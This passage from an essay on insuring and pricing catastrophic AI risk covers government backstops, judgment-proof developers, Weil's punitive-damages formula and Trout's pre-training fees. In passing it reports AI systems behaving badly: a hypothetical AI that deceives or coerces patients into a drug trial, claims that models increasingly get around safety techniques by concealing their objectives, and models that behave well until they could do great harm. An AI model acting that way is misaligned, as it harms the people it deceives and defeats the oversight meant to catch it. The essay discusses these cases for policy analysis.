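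The government would therefore have to offer developers something they want or compel them to take part. A cap on liability is the obvious offer, particularly for a company whose shareholders have just read that its insurance may not cover a catastrophe. Congress could instead make private insurance a condition of operating, as Trout proposes. A government could also wait until a developer is failing and demand a stake in return for a rescue. In 2008 the US government took almost 80% of the insurer AIG in return for an emergency loan, but by then it was too late to make AIG take less risk.

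### The case against

A government backstop can change how people behave even if it never pays out, so CSIS is too generous in arguing that, if AI turns out to be easy to insure, its backstop would never trigger "and thus would cost nothing". A developer whose liability stops at a fixed sum has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that sum. Insurers also have less reason to demand safeguards. Under the terrorism programme's terms, an insurer that has passed its deductible saves only 20 cents for every dollar of loss its customer avoids. The layered design is better in this respect, because insurers and developers would bear every dollar of loss until the pool ran out.

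The promise is also a subsidy if the government doesn't charge for it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 0.5% chance each year of a catastrophe that costs the government $79.5 billion. The promise would then be worth about $400 million a year. The developers' share of that would depend on what would happen without the backstop. If they would otherwise go bankrupt and leave victims unpaid, most of the benefit would go to the victims, which is a better use of public money than protecting shareholders.

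A backstop could also discourage private insurers from offering more cover themselves. After September 2001, insurers withdrew most of the war-risk cover that protected airlines against claims from people on the ground, and the US government began to sell it instead. It was still selling that cover in 2014, long after private insurers had returned. An AI backstop that covered losses above $500 million could stop insurers from ever offering $2 billion of cover. Congress could reduce this danger by raising the threshold every year, much as it steadily shrank the government's share of nuclear liability after 1975.

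Legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, cited by CSIS, argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will grow as cyber insurance did. They may well be right about the electricity company's ordinary losses. The cyber precedent is less reassuring for catastrophes, since cyber policies at Lloyd's exclude the worst state-backed attacks.

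### The expectation of rescue

Developers may already expect the government to rescue them after a catastrophe, which would weaken the objection that a backstop makes them careless. Eleven days after the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the airlines $5 billion in cash and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. The same law capped the liability of the two airlines whose planes had been hijacked at the amount of their insurance, and it set up a public fund that paid about $7 billion to the injured and to families of the dead. The airlines had not caused the attacks, and a developer whose own model blacked out a region would get less sympathy. But a government might still rescue it if hospitals and power companies couldn't work without its models.

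It is hard to know how far developers count on this. If they do, they already have a backstop, and refusing to pass a law would not remove it. It is a bad backstop because it costs them nothing and comes with no safety conditions.

How a government rescue affects owners' caution depends on whom it rescues. The safeguard in the earlier example of a $500 billion catastrophe is worth $50 million a year to owners who would lose their whole $50 billion stake. If they expect a rescue to leave them with $30 billion, they would lose only $20 billion, and the safeguard is worth $20 million a year to them. If the government instead pays the victims and lets the owners lose everything, the safeguard is still worth $50 million a year to the owners.

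Congress could write that rule into a backstop in advance, so that no federal money reached victims until the responsible developer's shareholders had lost their stake. The difficulty would be keeping the models running in the meantime. American regulators handle this problem with failed banks by selling the bank or running it themselves, often over a weekend. They protect insured depositors and usually leave shareholders with nothing. But they have special legal powers and a fund that banks pay into beforehand, and they have neither for an AI developer.

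## Which AI losses could neither insurers nor governments pay?

Political risk insurers can work out the most they could ever owe. The phosphate mine can't cost its insurers more than its $90 million limit. If host governments seized all of MIGA's insured projects on the same day, the agency and its reinsurers would together owe at most $42.9 billion, its gross exposure.

Liability to third parties has no such ceiling, and a policy limit caps only what the insurer pays. An engineered pandemic as costly to the United States as COVID-19 would cause about $16 trillion of harm, according to an estimate cited by Oxford Law Blogs. Trout and colleagues' $10 trillion figure counts only direct health-related losses. If a frontier developer owed the full $16 trillion and held a $2 billion policy, its insurer would pay $1 of every $8,000 owed.

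### What the shareholders stand to lose

Anthropic was worth $1.6 trillion at the end of its first week of trading in November 2026, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (2026). The share price has moved a good deal since, but the argument doesn't need an exact figure. Call the company's value W and the harm H. However large H is, the shareholders can lose no more than W, as in the earlier example of a $500 billion catastrophe. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes the same problem in start-ups that sell AI legal advice to thousands of users, where a much smaller harm would exceed the company's value.

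Suppose a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, and a court would make the developer pay for as much of the harm as it could afford.

| Harm (H) | Shareholders lose | Safeguard's yearly value to everyone | Its yearly value to shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | $20bn | $20m | $20m |
| $500bn | $500bn | $500m | $500m |
| $16tn | $1.6tn | $16bn | $1.6bn |
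| $32tn | $1.6tn | $32bn | $1.6bn |

If the safeguard cost $5 billion a year, it would be a bargain for the public in the pandemic case, but the shareholders would reject it. They would also gain nothing by paying for emergency measures that limited a $32 trillion disaster to $16 trillion. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would already have bankrupted the company, so further deaths would not affect its finances.

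In 2025 Trout tested whether frontier developers were judgment-proof against a $20 billion liability, which he took to be about the most insurers could cover for one company. The largest technology companies clearly weren't, but Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, might have been. Trout's earlier work had treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem, but he concluded, to his surprise, that the race for market share mattered more. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. Anthropic's value has since grown about 27-fold, which strengthens his conclusion for disasters that insurers could pay for but has little bearing on a $16 trillion pandemic.

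The victims could not collect W in any case. Much of a developer's value lies in its software, its reputation and its staff, who can leave. A disaster on this scale would probably ruin the share price long before a court ruled. If the shares fell by 80%, the victims could collect at most $320 billion, or 2% of their losses. W is therefore a reasonable measure of how much shareholders fear a catastrophe, but it overstates what victims could collect.

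### Losses that money can't repair

Compensation moves money from people a disaster spared to people it hurt. That works after a regional blackout, because the rest of the country still produces goods and pays taxes. After a pandemic that hit everyone, the government would be taxing the victims to pay them. It could still help the worst-off, but it could not fully compensate everyone. Tran argues that the worst AI harms would exceed any single state's capacity to respond, and they could cross borders, so victims in one country might depend on courts and taxpayers in another.

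OPIC waited twenty years for Vietnam to repay it, but both governments still existed at the end. A claim needs someone to make it, someone to decide it and someone to pay it, and a large enough catastrophe could remove all three. Levine (2025) describes the extreme case in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, writing that if AI wipes out humanity, there will be nobody left to sue, "so nobody will pay for that".

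People in the AI industry take the possibility of such losses seriously. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Trout quotes the same estimate for a civilisation-scale catastrophe, which might not kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but called the risk from current models low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

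Investors read those warnings and bought the shares anyway. Their purchases are not evidence that the risk is small, because an investor who expects that the catastrophe would kill them loses nothing extra by holding the shares. For the same reason, the price of a catastrophe bond could not reflect the risk of extinction.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Since nobody can collect after the worst disasters, law professor Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts collect beforehand through punitive damages. Courts award these on top of compensation for the victim's loss to deter the conduct.

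Weil's example is an AI system that is running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough willing patients, so it deceives or coerces some into taking part. They fall ill and sue. The system has shown that it will deceive people to reach a goal, and the developer was lucky that it did so in a drug trial. Weil would therefore charge the developer for the catastrophe that the same system might have caused, and divide the money among the people it did hurt. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives each plaintiff's share as:

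S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the harm that the developer should have expected from its system but could never be made to pay for. CP is the plaintiff's loss, and CT is the total loss of everyone who can sue. The E terms measure how much precautions against an injury reduce the catastrophic risk, relative to how much they reduce the injury. If precautions that halve one kind of injury also halve the catastrophic risk, E is 1, and if they cut that risk by only 10%, E is 0.2. EP is the value for the plaintiff's injury, and EA is the average for all the injuries.

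Suppose the system carried a 1-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If each of 8 billion lives counts as $10 million and future generations are left out, extinction would cost $80,000 trillion. N is a millionth of that, or $80 billion. A patient who suffered $2 million of a total $100 million in injuries would receive $1.6 billion in punitive damages if E were average.

That is 800 times the patient's loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards far above nine times the loss would satisfy the Constitution. Trout (2024) raises this objection in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* and adds that courts might struggle to find smaller harms related to the catastrophe. He also doubts that a developer would learn much from such an award about what to fix.

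The scheme also would not work for catastrophes that are unlikely to follow smaller harms, as Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability*. If a model behaved well until it could do enormous damage, nobody would have grounds to sue before then.

Developers might also learn to prevent the warning shots without reducing the underlying danger. Weil acknowledges this problem, and his formula partly addresses it. If the developer in the example halved the injuries to patients but made the system no safer in other ways, the remaining plaintiffs would still share $80 billion. But if it prevented every injury, it would owe nothing, even though the chance of extinction was still 1 in a million.

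Punitive damages also can't exceed what the company is worth. At $10 million a life, N reaches Anthropic's $1.6 trillion value when the chance of extinction is 1 in 50,000. Above that, the award would bankrupt the company and any additional risk would cost it nothing, so the judgment-proof problem returns. Amodei's and Hubinger's estimates are thousands of times higher, though they cover AI as a whole over many years, while Weil's formula applies to one system.

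Punitive damages also make liability harder to insure. Trout and colleagues note that lawmakers could make cover easier to sell by limiting or barring these damages, but that scholars disagree about whether this would benefit society. Lawmakers could instead allow punitive damages but exclude them from the insurance, so that a mutual would pay for the patients' injuries and the developer would pay the punitive damages.

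### A fee before training

Under Trout's AI Disaster Insurance Program, the government would cover disasters that private insurers can't, and would charge developers in advance, with a fee for each large training run. If experts thought a planned model had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $16 trillion pandemic, the fee would be $1.6 billion. The fee would buy insurance against disasters the government could pay for, but Trout accepts that the government could no more pay for extinction than the developer could, so for that risk the fee would in effect be a tax.

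The government has charged for such promises before. It set nuclear operators' fees by multiplying each plant's maximum power by a fixed rate, so running a plant more carefully did not lower its operator's fee. Trout wants fees that depend on the risk. A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate in a yearly survey how likely each kind is.

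Developers have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scheme Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. The scheme pays a bonus for answers that are more common than the experts predicted. Suppose the question is whether the chance of a disaster is above 1 in 1,000. If the experts predict on average that 20% will say yes, and 35% do, those who said yes earn the bonus. In theory, an expert who expects most others to be honest does best by being honest too.

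A bonus would have to be very large to outweigh a saving on a $1.6 billion fee. Trout therefore suggests that the government ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. The answers would then affect only its rivals' fees, so the developer would have no reason to understate the risk unless developers colluded to lower one another's fees. Trout proposes heavy fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers.

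The money would go back into safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more to projects with many contributors. Under the usual formula, called quadratic financing, a project that received $1 million from each of five developers would end up with $25 million in total, while a project that received $5 million from one developer would get nothing from the government. This would reduce free-riding on safety research, a problem that Weil thinks liability can't solve.

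Charging in advance also avoids the limit that W places on punitive damages, because a developer that can't afford the fee can't train the model. If extinction is valued at $80,000 trillion, the fee would be $800 million for a 1-in-100-million chance and $80 trillion for a 1-in-1,000 chance. A developer could easily pay the first, but the second would amount to a ban, so the effect of the fee depends on the estimated probability.

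### Who would estimate the risk?

The Bayesian Truth Serum rewards experts for reporting what they believe, but they may all be wrong. If AI experts disagreed about a $16 trillion disaster as widely as nuclear insurers and the government did about reactor accidents in the 1970s, the fee could be $40 billion on one estimate and $0.8 billion on the other. Too high a fee would stop useful work or push it abroad, but too low a fee may be worse, because officials might assume the risk was covered once the developer had paid.

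Under Weil's proposal, juries would have to produce the same kind of number. He suggests that they rely on experts who test the model for each route to a catastrophe. If the experts thought there was a 10% chance that the model could carry out a certain attack, and a 1-in-100,000 chance that it would do so if it could, they would put the chance of that attack at 1 in a million. Adding up the probabilities for each route gives only a minimum, since the experts will miss some routes. The jury would also have to ignore the fact that somebody got hurt, and ask what risk a reasonable developer would have estimated when it trained or released the model.

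Courts can force a developer to hand over its documents and can study an actual failure in detail. But two juries could choose figures ten times apart for the same model, years after its release. An agency is better placed to set a price because it would give every developer one figure before training began and could correct it the next year. However, its mistakes would affect the whole industry at once.

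Insurers and governments would both depend on tests that may be getting less reliable. Nolan reports that, according to the company's prospectus, Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

### Limits as well as prices

The uncertainty is the best argument for direct regulation. An official who sets a tax on factory smoke too low can raise it the following year, but nobody can correct a fee that was too low to prevent an extinction. When a pricing mistake could be irreversible, a regulator has good reason to forbid a dangerous step, for example by barring a developer from releasing a model until it passes certain tests. Choosing the pass mark still requires a judgement about risk, and much of the expertise is inside the companies. But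 the regulator would need to know only whether the danger was above some line, which is easier than estimating how large it is.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that liability law should mostly fill gaps until such regulation exists. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees, arguing that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers and their customers get most of the benefits of AI while other people bear most of the risk. His case is strong where the developer can pay, but the first argument is stronger for catastrophes beyond W, especially those without warning shots.

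Prices would still be useful alongside limits. A developer that has passed the regulator's tests has no further legal reason to make its model safer, but a fee would reward it for doing so. Trout also expects precautions against insurable disasters to make the unpayable ones less likely, to the extent that they have the same causes. He presents neither insurance nor fees as a substitute for regulation, and he takes seriously the worry that a successful private scheme would leave the government with little expertise of its own. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* he recommends that the fee programme have an expiry date or gradually shift more responsibility to developers.

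Punitive damages and fees would do little to restrain developers in other countries. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, but governments that see AI as a race have little reason to sign them. He also thinks liability only weakly restrains governments, since many are immune from lawsuits and officials respond more to politics than to damages. Nolan lists nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus. If the US government took over a frontier developer, as the new president took over the phosphate mine, it would pay Trout's fee to itself.
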